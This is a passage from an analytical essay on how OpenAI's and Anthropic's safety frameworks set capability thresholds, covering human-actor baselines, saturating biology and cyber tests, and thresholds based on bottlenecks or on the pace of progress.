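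The term "novice" is just as vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that it is unclear whether, to count as High, a model must enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that could mean 100 potential attackers or a million.

A company can't measure a baseline for hackers who work for states, because it can't give its tests to a classified unit. It could hire former members, but they would lack the unit's tools, its existing access and the colleagues who recruit spies. Any statement that a model has reached "state level" in hacking is therefore based on outsiders' estimates of what states can do.

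Baselines also move as people start to use AI. If "a novice" means someone with today's chatbots, each new model adds only a little to what he can already do, and a series of small improvements might never cross the threshold. The companies therefore fix the baseline to a date. OpenAI compares its novices with people who had the tools of 2021, and its researchers with their own productivity in 2024. Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. This is sensible, but each year it gets harder to find people who still work with only the older tools.

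### When the tests run out

Easy tests stop being useful before a model reaches the level that matters. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests in biology because scores may be near their ceiling. For the Critical level, it has introduced four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, mostly unpublished ones. Astra fell short on all four. OpenAI set the passing score for three of them partly by surveying 14 experts, and it concedes that choosing these scores was difficult. The experts' role here is to judge what would be alarming rather than to take the test.

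Another limitation of the new tests is that predicting which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria is at best a small part of what an expert would need to create a new weapon. A low score gives some reassurance about that part only.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold based on an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate such a researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy two weeks later.

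The difficulty was predictable, because comparing an AI with a junior researcher gets harder as the AI approaches that level, which is when the company most needs the comparison. While an AI is far below a junior researcher, anybody can name a task it fails. Once it does most of the job, whether it matches one depends on which remaining tasks are essential, how much help a human junior gets from colleagues, and whether the AI's speed makes up for its gaps.

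### Why keep the human actors?

Naming an actor ties a threshold to harm in a way that a test score can't. OpenAI tracks a danger only if AI would make possible something that current tools do not, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Biological weapons already exist, so the new danger lies in who could make them, and a threshold that left out the actor would not reflect this.

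Readers can also infer from the named actor how many people might try. The same weapon is a different problem if any science graduate can make it than if only a few hundred specialists can design it. Officials can understand this without knowing what is in a virology test, and they can ask their own specialists whether it is plausible.

Knowing the actor also helps in choosing safeguards. If the concern is people with basic training, Anthropic recommends filters that are hard to get around and protection against opportunistic theft of the model. If the concern is a well-funded team that could do without a leading specialist, it recommends security strong enough that even such teams would be unlikely to steal or alter the model.

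### Bottlenecks and outcomes

One alternative is to name the bottleneck an AI would remove, as OpenAI does for High cyber capability. This gives testers something narrower to look for than "as good as a criminal gang". It works only if the company has identified the right bottleneck. In biology, OpenAI hypothesizes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and biosecurity researchers disagree about how large that obstacle is. The High cyber level requires an AI to automate attacks or the discovery of flaws, but according to the critique of OpenAI's framework, an AI might make human hackers far more productive before it automated either.

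A threshold can also name an outcome, which avoids having to define the human actor. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace its research staff, but also if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's illustration, effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year (3-fold from more hardware times 3-fold from better methods), so it would grow 81-fold in a year at double pace, as much as in two normal years.

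A threshold based on the pace of progress requires an estimate of what the pace would have been without AI. In July 2026 Anthropic said its threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown that had other causes, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. A weapons threshold based on outcomes would be met only after an attack. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which OpenAI labels a lagging indicator.

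A company could combine these approaches by naming an actor to explain why a threshold matters and a specific task to decide whether a model has reached it. The task would need more detail than OpenAI's cyber levels now provide. The term "hardened" is unclear unless the level specifies against whom, and OpenAI's experts discovered only after Astra's first success that the browser they had given it lacked some protections. If the level had listed products, in the versions the public uses and with their normal defences switched on, the experts would have known in advance what counted.
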